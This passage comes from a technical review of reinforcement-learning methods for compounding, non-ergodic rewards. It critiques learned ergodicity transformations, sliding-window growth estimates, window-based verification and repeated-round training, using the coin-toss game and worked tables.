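The relearned score is highest for the smallest stake above zero, because dividing by the size of the noise favors stakes that produce little noise. Baumann and colleagues avoided this in their coin-toss experiment by learning h only once. A designer who needs to relearn it can fix the scale, for example by requiring h to have a slope of 1 at a wealth of 100. Multiplying h by a positive number doesn't affect whether its changes are ergodic, and with a fixed scale the best stake is again 0.25.

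### Cart-pole and reacher

Baumann and colleagues tested ergodic REINFORCE on two standard control tasks. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In reacher, it steers a two-part arm so that the tip follows a target. They changed the equipment between training and testing to see whether the policies were robust. They cited earlier work in control theory that links robustness against heavy-tailed returns with robustness against errors in the model. They trained each algorithm five times.

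| | Cart-pole | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 1,000 of 100 steps | 500 of 200 steps |
| Test episodes | 100 of 200 steps | 100 of 200 steps |
| Change before testing | Pole length from 0.5 to 1 | Length of one link from 1 to 1.5 |
| Result | Ergodic REINFORCE slightly closer to the optimum of 200 | Ergodic REINFORCE coped with the change, while ordinary REINFORCE ended near the minimum reward |

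Neither task has compounding rewards, so neither tests the problem that the logarithm solves. Baumann and colleagues count cart-pole's rewards as non-ergodic because the task has an absorbing state: the episode ends when the pole falls. But its rewards are bounded, like the delivery robot's, and an agent that maximises its total reward already has a reason to keep the pole up.

The definition of h also gives no reason to expect an improvement in cart-pole. An optimum of 200 in 200 steps implies a reward of 1 per step. The squared change is then always 1, so h is a straight line with slope 1 and the transformed rewards are the same as the original ones. The printed formula also gives a straight line, but with slope e. If the algorithm averages over the steps played, a pole that falls after 10 steps gets the same score as one that stays up for 100. If it divides by a fixed 100 steps, the score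 is the ordinary return on another scale. The small advantage must come from something else, such as chance differences among five runs or a change in the size of the updates.

The large difference in the reacher task is harder to explain. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the distance to the target, as in a robot-arm example Baumann and colleagues discuss elsewhere in the paper. When the arm moves smoothly, the slope of h is close to one over the current distance, so h falls by about 1 at every step. An episode that stays close to the target then gets nearly the same score as one that stays far away, and any difference comes only from errors in the smoothing. Either the program did not follow the definition or the benefit came from a side effect of the transformation. The experiment is evidence that ergodic REINFORCE can produce a more robust policy in one task, but not that ergodic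 increments are the cause.

In an appendix, Baumann and colleagues also used h to score learning curves when tuning the settings of other algorithms. Over five training runs per task, h did about as well as a specialised scoring function in cart-pole and better in reacher. They wanted to run the same comparison on the coin-toss game, but the returns became too large for the software.

### Constant variance is not enough

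Even with perfect data, the method guarantees only that the changes in h have roughly the same spread at every return, which is not enough to make them ergodic. Suppose a return starts at 0 and changes at each step by random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, plus 0.5 if the return is above zero or minus 0.5 if it is below. The spread is practically the same everywhere, so the method yields a straight line and leaves the rewards unchanged. But every run eventually drifts in one direction, and its average reward converges to either +0.5 or −0.5, even though the expected reward is 0 at every step. In Peters and Adamou's terms, the noise allows a straight line, but the trend does not meet their condition.

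A statistical test could catch some of these failures. Britto (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Ergodicity Transformations in Time Series Analysis*, proposes a method that ends with such tests. He uses a family of curves with one parameter λ, which runs from the logarithm at λ = 0 to a straight line at λ = 1. He transforms the series with each curve and keeps the λ for which a standard ergodic model best fits the changes. He then tests whether the transformed changes satisfy the model's assumptions, for instance whether their mean and variance stay constant and whether correlations between them fade quickly.

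Britto simulated 1,000 paths of geometric Brownian motion and 1,000 of ordinary Brownian motion at each of several lengths, from 50 to 800 daily observations. In the longer series, the estimates of λ were close to the correct values of 0 for geometric and 1 for ordinary Brownian motion. When he raised the starting level from 1 to 100, however, the method could no longer reliably identify ordinary Brownian motion. It then typically moves by less than 1% of its level over 800 days, and over such a narrow range a logarithm is almost indistinguishable from a straight line. Geometric Brownian motion does not have this problem because its movements scale with its starting level. Britto warns that a flat likelihood curve indicates weak data, not support for any particular λ. A reinforcement learning agent whose recorded returns cover only a narrow range would face the same difficulty.

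Britto also applied the method to a database of US economic statistics and used the transformed series for forecasting. Across 245 series, his transformations gave a lower mean forecast error (1.157) than a standard method that stabilises the variance of the levels instead of the changes (1.307), but a slightly higher one than the database's recommended choice between logarithms and untransformed values (1.143). He did not test the method on a learning agent.

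### What a function of the return leaves out

The function h depends only on the accumulated return. In their 2026 review, Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that in complex environments it should probably depend on the agent's state and actions too. For example, an agent might be able to either play the coin-toss game or work for a fixed wage of 10. The wage raises the logarithm of wealth by 0.095 if the agent has 100, but by only 0.001 if it has 10,000. A logarithm gives steady changes for the game and a linear function gives them for the wage, but no function of wealth alone does both. Baumann and colleagues note that their method learns the transformation separately from the policy, and that learning the two together would be harder.

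Sometimes no function of wealth makes the expected growth rate match the long-run rate, even for a single activity. In a time lottery, the amount of a payment is certain but its date is random. Suppose 100 arrives after either 1 day or 9 days, with equal probability. The two possible growth rates are 100 and 11.1 a day, so the expected growth rate is 55.6. But someone who plays again after each payment waits 5 days on average and earns 20 a day in the long run. As *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) explains, transforming wealth can't close this gap. Wealth grows additively here, so the appropriate h is already linear, and only the timing is uncertain. A learning agent faces a similar choice between the two rates if its actions take varying amounts of time and it measures growth per action.

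The method also needs a record of returns before it can estimate anything. This suits REINFORCE, which waits until the end of an episode to update its policy, but not algorithms that learn after every step. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, conclude that the approach is basically limited to offline or episodic learning. They assume that an ergodicity transformation exists, but their own algorithm estimates the growth rate directly from recent rewards without finding the transformation. Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, leave the rewards unchanged and alter the training, objecting that earlier approaches require advance knowledge of the dynamics and the matching transformation. That is true of choosing the logarithm by hand, but learning a transformation from data requires only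 a recorded run representative of what the agent will later encounter.

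## Estimating long-run growth from a sliding window of rewards

Sheng and Baumann's agent estimates its growth from a few consecutive rewards and adds the estimate to the usual objective. The estimate is easy to compute, but it is not a growth rate, and how well it works as a proxy for one depends heavily on the number of rewards in the window.

### The combined objective

The agent maximises

(1 − λ) × E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] + λ × G,

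where G is the time-average growth rate under the agent's policy and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and at λ = 1 only growth counts. In between, growth acts as a regulariser, a term that designers add to an objective to steer the agent away from certain solutions.

The two terms are on very different scales. In the coin-toss game with γ = 0.9 and a starting wealth of 100, the expected discounted return is about 91 at full stake and 14 at the Kelly fraction. The corresponding growth rates are −0.053 and 0.006. The difference in growth rates therefore outweighs the difference in returns only if λ is above 0.9992. If the agent counted its wealth in hundreds, so that it started with 1, a λ of 0.93 would be enough. With γ = 0.99, the expected return is infinite for every stake above about 0.2, and no λ below 1 is large enough.

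### From a growth rate to a window score

To find out what G is when conditions vary, Sheng and Baumann suppose that the accumulated reward follows geometric Brownian motion, with a growth rate μᵢ and a volatility σᵢ that depend on the current state i. They prove that a single run then has the time-average growth rate

g = Σ dᵢ × (μᵢ − σᵢ²/2),

where dᵢ is the long-run share of time spent in state i. The proof divides a long run into stretches during which the state stays the same. Over each stretch the logarithm of the accumulated reward changes by (μᵢ − σᵢ²/2) times the stretch's length, plus noise. When we add up the stretches and divide by the total time, the noise vanishes and each state counts in proportion to dᵢ.

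For example, suppose an investment has μ = 0.06 at all times, but a volatility of 0.1 in calm periods and 0.6 in turbulent ones. If five sixths of the time is calm, its long-run growth rate is (5/6) × 0.055 + (1/6) × (−0.12), or about 0.026, even though its expected value grows at 0.06.

This result does not fit Sheng and Baumann's initial setting. They assume a finite decision process whose chain is irreducible and aperiodic, and define the reward as a function of the state and action alone. By the second theorem on ergodic chains and rewards, such rewards are always asymptotically ergodic, so the agent would have no mismatch to correct. The mismatch arises in the proposition because the reward is proportional to what the agent has already accumulated, which is not part of the state.

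Sheng and Baumann next write that in the long run each accumulated reward equals g times the one before. This is a slip, because g is a logarithmic rate and the accumulated reward grows by a factor of eᵍ at each step. At the Kelly fraction, g is 0.0062 and the factor is 1.0062, whereas an agent that multiplied its wealth by 0.0062 would lose over 99% of it in one round. Because eᵍ increases with g, the mistake doesn't affect which policy grows fastest, but it does change the size of the growth term relative to the expected return.

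The usual estimate of the growth factor is the geometric mean, which is the N-th root of the ratio between the accumulated reward now and N steps earlier. Sheng and Baumann see two problems with it. Roots of negative numbers are not defined, and if the accumulated reward is negative at both times, the ratio is positive even when things are getting worse. They therefore replace the ratio with the sum of the N rewards in a window,

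S = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ (with n = N),

and define the modified geometric mean as

Ĝ = sign(S) × |S|^(1/N).

The sum S is the accumulated reward at the end of the window minus the accumulated reward at the start. The estimate therefore takes the root of a difference, whereas the geometric mean takes the root of a ratio, so the two can behave quite differently.

### Two rounds of the coin-toss game

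With N = 1, the score is the reward, and an agent that maximises the expected score stakes everything. With N = 2, the score is the signed square root of the total gain over two rounds. Suppose the agent has 100 and stakes the same fraction F in each round.

| Two tosses | Probability | Gain at F = 1 | Score | Gain at F = 0.25 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 25% | 125 | 11.18 | 26.56 | 5.15 |
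| One of each | 50% | −10 | −3.16 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Two tails | 25% | −64 | −8.00 | −19 | −4.36 |
| Average | | 10.25 | −0.79 | 2.52 | 0.76 |

The full stake has the higher average gain but the lower average score, because the root shrinks the large win from two heads more than it shrinks the small loss from one head and one tail. The stake with the highest average score is about 0.32, close to the Kelly fraction of 0.25. Its long-run growth is 0.57% a round, compared with 0.62% at the Kelly fraction. The average score is positive for stakes up to about 0.56, although an agent that stakes more than half its wealth loses in the long run.

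Unlike a growth rate, the score also depends on the agent's wealth. With N = 2, an agent with 10,000 gets ten times the score of an agent with 100 for the same stake and tosses. An agent that plans several windows ahead therefore benefits from being richer later, which moves its best stake towards 0.5, where the expected square root of wealth grows fastest. If the agent adds up the scores of successive windows with γ = 0.99, the best constant stake rises from 0.32 to about 0.40, and long-run growth falls to 0.40% a round.

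### Longer windows

We might expect a longer window to give a better estimate, because the growth rate is defined as a limit. If we remove the randomness, we can see what the score converges to. The table assumes a starting wealth of 100.

| What happens each round | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth grows by 5% | 3.20 | 1.51 | 1.099 | 1.055 | 1.05 |
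| Wealth grows by 1% | 1.42 | 1.26 | 1.053 | 1.015 | 1.01 |
| Wealth shrinks by 1% | −1.41 | −1.25 | −1.042 | −1.005 | −1 |
| Wealth shrinks by 50% | −8.66 | −1.58 | −1.047 | −1.005 | −1 |
| A steady gain of 10 | 4.47 | 1.58 | 1.072 | 1.009 | 1 |
| A steady gain of 1 | 1.41 | 1.26 | 1.047 | 1.007 | 1 |

The score converges to the true growth factor for compounding gains, as intended, but to −1 for compounding losses, however quickly wealth shrinks. This is because an agent can't lose more than it has, and the N-th root of any fixed amount tends to 1 as N grows. With a long window, an agent whose options all shrink its wealth would learn almost nothing about which one is least bad.

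Differences in steady additive rewards also disappear from the score as N grows. The N-th root of N times any positive number tends to 1, so a policy that earns 10 a step approaches the same score as one that earns 1. Many standard tasks, including cart-pole, have rewards of this kind.

Randomness causes a further problem with compounding gains. In a window of 100 rounds, almost any gain has a score slightly above 1 and almost any loss has a score slightly below −1. The average score is therefore close to the chance of finishing the window ahead minus the chance of finishing behind. As the previous section showed, an agent at the Kelly fraction has a 69% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses, compared with 86% for an agent with a tiny stake.

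| Window length N | Stake with the highest average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 100 | Just under 0.05 |

At N = 100, the best stake scores about 0.75 and the Kelly fraction about 0.41. The Kelly fraction is best in the limit, but it takes several thousand rounds for its chance of being behind to become so small that differences in the growth factor decide the ranking. A window of ten rounds happens to give nearly the right stake because the errors of short and long windows roughly cancel there. In a game with other odds, they would cancel at a different N.

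Even at N = 10, an agent would have trouble finding the best stake. All stakes between 0.1 and 0.4 have average scores between 0.32 and 0.34, while the scores of individual windows have a standard deviation of about 1.3. If the agent compared a stake of 0.1 with the Kelly fraction, it would need about 15,000 windows at each stake before the difference between their average scores equalled one standard error. The full stake is much easier to rule out because its average score is −0.33.

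### The root and the size of losses

The signed root makes an agent risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. With N = 2, a certain gain of 50 scores 7.07 and an even chance of gaining 0 or 100 scores 5 on average, so the agent prefers the certain gain. For losses of the same sizes, the scores are −7.07 and −5, so the agent prefers the gamble.

The effect gets stronger as N increases. With N = 5, a certain loss of 1 scores −1. A 10% chance of losing 10,000 scores only −0.63, because the fifth root of 10,000 is about 6.3. The agent would therefore accept an expected loss of 1,000 to avoid a certain loss of 1. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to keep agents away from policies that occasionally end in disaster.

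Other researchers have used similar functions in reinforcement learning for other reasons. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) replaces the discounted future value γv with (v + 1)^γ − 1 for positive v, and uses the mirror image of this function for negative v. In the paper's example, one action leads to a state worth 1, and another leads to a state worth 2/p with probability p and otherwise to nothing. The second action is worth twice as much on average, but with γ = 0.5 and p = 0.01 the first scores 0.41 and the second 0.13, so the agent takes the safe action. Because the function is symmetric, the same agent would choose a 1% chance of losing 200 over a certain loss of 1.

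A designer can also apply a root and then undo it. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, wanted one algorithm, with the same settings throughout, to learn each of 42 Atari video games, whose scores differ enormously in size. Their network stores values compressed by

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

To update an estimate, the agent expands the stored value of the next state with the inverse of h, adds the reward, and compresses the sum with h. Pohlen and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged if the environment is deterministic.

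In a random environment, even this root can affect the choice. At the last step of an episode, a certain reward of 50 is stored as 6.64 and an even chance of 0 or 120 as 5.60, so the agent would take the 50 although the gamble pays 60 on average. In the modified geometric mean, the root is never undone, so it can change the ranking of policies in deterministic environments too. For example, with N = 2, gains of 100 and 0 in two successive windows give a total score of 10, while gains of 49 in both give 14.

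### What the Bellman operator can and cannot rank

Sheng and Baumann first analyse an ideal agent that knows the growth rate G of the best policy. They define a Bellman operator, a rule that turns one set of value estimates into a better one. For a single step, the new estimate for action a in state s is

E[(1 − λ)r + (1 − γ)λG + γ × max q(s′, a′)].

The factor 1 − γ scales the growth rate at each step so that its discounted contributions over all future steps add up to λG. The N-step operator applies this rule N times. Sheng and Baumann prove that the operator is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different sets of estimates shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ^N of its former size. With γ = 0.99 and N = 5, each application shrinks that difference by at least 4.9%. Repeated application therefore converges to the same solution from any starting point.

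But the solution is not useful, because G is the same number for every state and action. Let q* be the values in the ordinary problem with λ = 0. The solution is then

q = (1 − λ)q* + λG,

as one can check by putting it into the operator. For any λ below 1, this ranks actions exactly as q* does, so the ideal agent behaves like an ordinary one. At λ = 1 every action in every state has the value G, as Sheng and Baumann point out themselves, and the agent has no basis for choosing.

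The machine from the first section is an example of how the operator differs from the objective. Its rewards are additive, so its growth rate is its average reward. In this example, γ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and the machine is worn today.

| Policy | Discounted return | Growth rate | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service the machine whenever it is worn | 3.6 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Never service it | 8 | 4 | 5.2 |

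The objective favours servicing the worn machine, but the Bellman operator, given G = 7.5, assigns 7.65 to running it and 6.45 to servicing it, so an agent that follows the operator never services it. Running the worn machine for one more day doesn't lower the long-run average, as long as the agent services it eventually. The operator adds the same G whatever the agent does today, so running has the higher value every day. Sheng and Baumann state that the best values under their objective are a solution of the operator. That holds only if the objective's best policy also has the highest discounted return.

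(The unserviced machine violates their assumption that every state can be reached from every other, but a tiny chance that a worn machine recovers by itself would repair this without changing the ranking.)

Average-reward methods have long faced the same difficulty. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) explains that the average reward does not indicate which states are more desirable than others. These methods therefore also learn a differential value, or bias, which is the expected sum of future rewards after subtracting the average reward from each. *Quotient-Categorical Representations for Bellman-Compatible Average-Reward Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the bias distinguishes states and policies with the same average reward, and that policy improvement relies on it.

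For the serviced machine, a good state has a bias 12.5 higher than a worn one. Servicing a worn machine earns −5 and raises the bias by 12.5, for a total of 7.5, while running it earns 4 and leaves the bias unchanged. An agent that compared these totals would correctly choose servicing, which is better by 3.5. Sheng and Baumann's operator has no such bias term for growth.

### The learning algorithm

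In practice the agent replaces G with the estimate Ĝ from its window. The method builds on multi-step Q-learning, which adds up several rewards before using the estimated value of the state it has reached. Let δ be the discounted sum of the N rewards in the window. The agent then moves q(sₜ, aₜ) a little towards

(1 − λ)δ + λ(1 − γ^N)Ĝ + γ^N × max q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the state after the window.

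The paper's listing of the algorithm omits the factor γ^N from the last term and takes s′ one step too early. Both are probably misprints, since the ordinary multi-step rule earlier in the paper is correct on both points. Without the factor, if an agent kept playing the coin-toss game at λ = 1 with a positive average score, its estimates would keep rising forever. With γ = 0.99, N = 2 and an average score of 0.76, the estimates would grow by about 0.015 with every full update.

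A setting called e determines how the window moves. With e = 0, the agent replaces the oldest reward with the newest one after each step, so successive windows overlap. With e = 1, it starts a new window only when the last one is complete. A run of 1,000 steps contains 996 overlapping windows of length 5 but only 200 separate ones. The overlapping windows provide more updates, but neighbouring windows share four of their five rewards, so each new window adds little information. They may also mix rewards from different policies, because the agent updates its policy after every step.

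The convergence proof doesn't cover this algorithm, even apart from the estimate. The operator in the proof chooses the best action at each of the N steps. The algorithm uses the rewards of the actions the agent took, including exploratory ones, and picks the best action only at the end of the window. *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes the same problem in multi-step Q-learning, which does not correct for the difference between the agent's behaviour and the policy it is trying to evaluate. With more than one step, it is unclear which policy the estimated values describe.

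The algorithm can still learn at λ = 1, where the ideal agent can't, because the score of a two-round window depends strongly on what the agent has just staked. A true growth rate would be the same after any single action, so a better estimate of it would not necessarily help the agent learn.

### Lunar Lander, Cart-Pole and the coin toss

Sheng and Baumann tested the algorithm in two simulated tasks. In Lunar Lander, the agent has to land a spacecraft, and the reward depends on the craft's angle and energy use, among other things. In their version of Cart-Pole, the agent earns +1 for each step on which the pole stays up and −1 if it falls.

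| | Lunar Lander | Cart-Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Learning method | Multi-step Q-learning with a neural network | Multi-step Q-learning with discretised states |
| Window length N | 2 | 5 |
| Windows | Separate | Overlapping |
| Baseline | λ = 0, overlapping windows | λ = 0, overlapping windows |
| Result | Better than the baseline at every λ above 0 | Better than the baseline at most values of λ |

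The researchers report that the median and mean cumulative reward rose in both tasks. Their evidence is a pair of plots showing the distribution of cumulative reward over 100 episodes at each λ. The paper gives no numerical scores and does not say how many times they trained each agent, so it is hard to judge how large the improvement was and how much of it was due to chance.

Another weakness of the Lunar Lander comparison is that, as Sheng and Baumann describe it, the baseline uses overlapping windows and the new method uses separate ones, so the two differ in more than λ. A run with λ = 0 and separate windows would show how much of the improvement comes from the windows alone, but Sheng and Baumann don't discuss one.

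In Cart-Pole, the growth term is too small to have much direct effect at most values of λ. Suppose γ is 0.99, a common choice. If the pole stays up for a whole window, the discounted sum of rewards is 4.90. The score is the fifth root of 5, or 1.38, and multiplying it by 1 − γ^N gives 0.068. At λ = 0.5, the update therefore contains 2.45 from the ordinary rewards and 0.034 from growth. The two contributions are equal only when λ is about 0.986. Over most of the range of λ, raising it mainly shrinks the rewards. This doesn't change the best policy, but it can change how fast an agent learns, for instance by making its initial estimates large compared with the rewards.

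Neither task has compounding rewards, and Sheng and Baumann call the rewards in Cart-Pole relatively ergodic. The results suggest that the modified update can help ordinary multi-step Q-learning in some settings, for reasons that may have little to do with ergodicity. The experiments do not compare the update with a learned transformation or an established risk-sensitive method.

Baumann and colleagues later applied the algorithm to the coin-toss game with λ = 1 in their 2026 review and found that it learned a winning strategy. They show this in a plot of sample runs but do not state the window length, the stake the agent chose or its typical final wealth, so the result can't be compared with the median of 17,517 that PPO reached with a learned transformation. A winning strategy is expected even though the score is not a growth rate, because any constant stake between 0 and 0.5 wins in the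 long run and the calculation for N = 2 predicts a stake in that range.

The review also notes that the algorithm works only with a discrete set of actions, so in the coin-toss game it must choose from a fixed list of stakes. Another limitation it lists is that a designer has to tune both λ and N. The best stakes above suggest that tuning N will be difficult, because N affects both how the agent values risk and how far it looks ahead.

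### Windows as a guarantee

Researchers in formal verification prove mathematically that a system meets its specification. They use sliding windows to require that the system repeatedly achieve a good average reward within a limited time, not to estimate its long-run average reward.

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013), in *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows*, introduced the idea for games between a system and an opponent. The designer sets a threshold and a maximum length ℓ. From every position in the run, the average reward must reach the threshold over some stretch of at most ℓ steps. A bad reward is therefore acceptable if the system makes up for it within ℓ steps. One version of the requirement applies from the first step, and a weaker one applies only from some later point on. The designer can also leave ℓ unspecified and require only that the condition hold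 for some ℓ.

A run that meets the requirement has a long-run average at or above the threshold, since it consists of successive stretches that each do. The converse is false, because an opponent may let the system recover from every loss but make it wait longer each time. The long-run average then meets the threshold, but no fixed ℓ is enough. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this can happen only when the highest average the system can guarantee equals the threshold. If the system can guarantee an average strictly above the threshold, it can also guarantee a good stretch within (n − 1)(nW + 1) steps, where n is the number of states and W is the largest reward or loss, measured from the threshold in whole units. With 5 states and W = 10, that is 204 steps.

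When chance replaces the opponent, a high long-run average no longer guarantees that the system meets a window requirement. In *Life is Random, Time is Not*, Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues (2019) extended these requirements to Markov decision processes and gave an example in which the long-run average meets the threshold but the requirement fails with probability one for every fixed window length ℓ. Each time the system falls behind, it has a small chance of not recovering within ℓ steps. Because it falls behind infinitely often, it almost surely exceeds that limit infinitely often.

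The same happens to the machine that its operator services whenever it is worn. Its average reward is 7.5 a day, but suppose the designer requires an average of at least 5 within ten days. A service gives a reward of −5 and the next day gives 10, so if the machine then stays in good order for another day, the three-day average is 5. If it wears out again at once, the operator has to service it again and the average drops further below 5. After about 3% of services, the average is still below 5 ten days later. A longer limit makes such failures rarer but never rules them out.

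The highest threshold that this operator can always meet within two days is 2.5, the machine's average if it wears out after every day of work. An operator who never services the machine can always meet a threshold of 4, because it earns at least that much every day. Servicing the machine every time it wears out gives the higher long-run average, but it can't guarantee an average of 3, because a window requirement that must never fail has to hold even under the worst possible luck, not just the typical luck that determines the long-run average.

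To find the best policy for a given ℓ, Brihaye and colleagues add two numbers to the state, the length of the current stretch and its total so far relative to the threshold. The agent needs to track only one stretch at a time, because when its total first reaches the threshold, every stretch that began after it has also reached the threshold by then, and the agent can restart the count. For the machine with a threshold of 5 and ℓ = 10, this gives 2 × 11 × 101 = 2,222 states. Storing the last ten rewards instead could require up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, because three different rewards are possible each day.

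The agent then looks for the policy most likely to make every stretch reach the threshold within ℓ steps. If the requirement applies only from some point on, an algorithm can solve this problem in time polynomial in the size of the process and ℓ. If it applies from the first step, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *Expectation in Stochastic Games with Prefix-independent Objectives* (2024) instead uses windows to measure performance, and shows how to compute the expected value of this measure in games that involve both chance and an opponent.

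In the coin-toss game, a requirement of this kind would be far stricter than maximising growth. If the agent must never go more than ℓ rounds without at least breaking even, any stake above zero eventually fails, because a run of ℓ tails is certain to occur. This includes the Kelly fraction as well as the full stake, so only an agent that never plays satisfies the requirement.

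## Training over repeated rounds without changing the reward

Verbruggen and colleagues change only how the agent trains, not its reward or objective. During training, the agent faces the same choice M times within an episode, and its wealth carries over between rounds. When M is greater than 1, the agent experiences compounding, which it never does if each episode ends after one choice, and its choices move towards those that maximise long-run growth. The researchers first tried this with simple learning rules in *Reinforcement learning in path-dependent, non-ergodic contexts* (2025), and a year later with neural networks. The shift towards growth-maximising choices is puzzling, because repeating the choice doesn't change which policy has the highest expected wealth.

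### A safe action and a risky one

In the first test, a safe action multiplies the agent's wealth by 1.2. A risky action multiplies it by 0.5 with probability p and by 2 otherwise. An agent that maximises expected wealth is indifferent between the two when

0.5p + 2(1 − p) = 1.2, which gives p = 0.8/1.5 ≈ 0.533.

An agent that maximises long-run growth compares logarithms instead, and is indifferent when

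p ln 0.5 + (1 − p) ln 2 = ln 1.2, which gives p = ln(2/1.2)/ln 4 ≈ 0.368.

Between these two values, the better action depends on the criterion. At p = 0.45, for example, the risky action multiplies wealth by 1.325 on average, but if an agent always takes it, its wealth grows by only about 7% a round in the long run, compared with 20% for the safe action.

Verbruggen and colleagues trained 40 separate agents for each combination of p and M, with 10,000 episodes per agent. They used deep Q-learning, which replaces Q-learning's table of values with a neural network. The network was very small, with one hidden layer of 16 units. It received the agent's current wealth, which started each episode at 1, and estimated the value of each action. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of safe choices at each p and defined the switching point as the value of p where the curve crossed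 one half.

With M = 1, the agents switched close to 0.533. As M increased, the switching point moved quickly towards 0.368. The paper plots the switching points without listing their values, so the effect of a given number of rounds is hard to determine exactly. According to Verbruggen and colleagues, the networks needed fewer repetitions than the simpler learning rules of 2025.

The 2025 experiments also included a version with a separate state for each round. According to a 2026 review by Baumann and colleagues, agents in that version took longer to shift, and did so only with Monte Carlo updates, which use the outcome of a whole episode rather than a single step.

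### Choosing how much to invest

In the second test, the agent chooses what fraction of its wealth to invest. Each round, the invested part triples with probability p and otherwise shrinks to a fifth. Expected wealth is highest if the agent invests nothing when p is below 0.8/2.8 ≈ 0.286 and everything when p is above it. The Kelly fraction starts to rise at the same point, but gradually, as 1.75p − 0.5, and reaches 1 only at p ≈ 0.857.

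| Chance of the good outcome | Stake that maximises expected wealth | Its long-run growth per round | Kelly fraction | Its long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | −55% | 0.025 | +0.05% |
| 0.5 | 1 | −23% | 0.375 | +11% |
| 0.7 | 1 | +33% | 0.725 | +44% |
| 0.9 | 1 | +129% | 1 | +129% |

Because the stake can be any fraction, Verbruggen and colleagues used an actor-critic method, with one network to choose the stake and another to estimate the return. The agent started each episode with a wealth of 10 and chose one fraction to stake in all M rounds. Its only reward was the total change in wealth at the end. They trained 20 agents for 100,000 episodes for each value of M (1, 2, 5, 10 and 20) and measured the mean squared difference between the learned stakes and the Kelly fraction.

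At M = 1, the learned policy was close to all or nothing. Its error relative to the Kelly fraction fell as M increased. The researchers describe the match as near-perfect, and strong even with relatively few repetitions.

Each of these agents trained at a single value of p. In an appendix, Verbruggen and colleagues also trained agents across the whole range by drawing a new p for every episode. These agents moved towards the Kelly fraction too, but training was much harder to stabilise and required more episodes and longer games. The appendix describes their behaviour with few repetitions as an expected-value strategy that stakes too little. That can't be right, because the expected-value stake in this problem is never below the Kelly fraction. If the agents did stake too little, they were not maximising expected wealth.

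Baumann and colleagues applied the actor-critic version to the coin-toss game in 2026. They tested the trained agent first by repeating its chosen stake, then by feeding its current wealth, rescaled, back into the network before every toss. In both tests it did better than an agent trained on single rounds, but they show only sample runs and don't report typical final wealth.

### What repetition leaves unchanged

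After M rounds, always taking the safe action gives an expected wealth of 1.2ᴹ times the starting amount, and always taking the risky one gives (2 − 1.5p)ᴹ times. Raising both factors to the same power doesn't change which is larger, so the switching point that maximises expected wealth is p = 0.533 for every M. Mixing the two actions doesn't help, because each round multiplies expected wealth by the mean factor of the action taken. The same argument applies to the portfolio, where expected wealth increases with the stake whenever p is above 0.286, however many rounds there are.

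Discounting does not move the optimum either, for the same reason as in the coin-toss game. The paper is not entirely clear about what reward the Q-learning agent received, because it sometimes uses "reward" to mean the multiplier itself. If the network added up multipliers instead of changes in wealth, its rewards would not compound, but the best switching point would still be 0.533.

An agent that switches near 0.368 has therefore failed to maximise the expected return it was trained on. This helps anyone who wants growth, but the failure needs an explanation.

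Verbruggen and colleagues argue that with enough repetitions, the agent experiences mostly typical outcomes, so it learns the growth rate of the process. In the 2026 review, Baumann and colleagues add that runs with excessive growth become exceptionally rare over time, and conclude that the expected value comes to resemble the most likely value. Such runs do become rare, but the conclusion holds only for an average over the runs the agent has seen. The true expected value moves further from the typical one. At p = 0.45, after 20 rounds of the risky action, expected wealth is 278 times the starting amount and median wealth is 4 times.

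### How rare the decisive runs are

This suggests that the shift is a sampling error. An agent estimates expected wealth from a limited number of episodes, and if these don't include the rare lucky runs that dominate the expectation, it underestimates the risky action's expected wealth. Peters and Klein's theorem, that the mean of a fixed number of runs eventually grows at the time-average rate, supports this explanation for very long episodes. Verbruggen and colleagues did not test the explanation, so it remains an inference for their experiments. We can check how plausible it is by using the earlier estimate to calculate how many runs the two-action test would need at p = 0.45.

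| Rounds M | Expected wealth, always risky | Wealth, always safe | Chance that risky beats safe | Runs needed to estimate the risky average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 55% | 1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 26% | 2 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 6.2 | 27% | 6 |
| 20 | 278 | 38 | 25% | 34 |
| 50 | 1.3 million | 9,100 | 13% | 6,700 |

The last column gives only orders of magnitude, but it is evidence against the sampling explanation. An agent that properly averaged all of its 10,000 episodes would have enough data for about 50 rounds. If its switching point has already moved most of the way after a few rounds, a shortage of lucky runs in the training data can't explain the shift.

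The portfolio problem is similar. With p = 0.5, M = 20 and everything invested, a starting wealth of 10 has an expected final value of about 121,000 and a median of 0.06. Runs with at least 19 wins account for 64% of that expected value and occur about once in 50,000 episodes. Even an agent that staked everything in all 100,000 episodes would see only about two of them, so their rarity could well explain the trained agent's caution. With M = 5, however, runs that win every round account for 72% of the expected value and occur once in 32 episodes, so an agent would see thousands of them.

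The number of episodes that influence the agent's estimates at any one time matters more than the total, and it can be far smaller. The Q-learning agents had a learning rate of 0.8, which is extremely high for a neural network, and the printed algorithm makes one update per episode from just two recent transitions. Such a network may largely forget what it learned a few episodes ago. A recent loss can also make the agent avoid the risky action, so it gathers little evidence that would correct its estimate.

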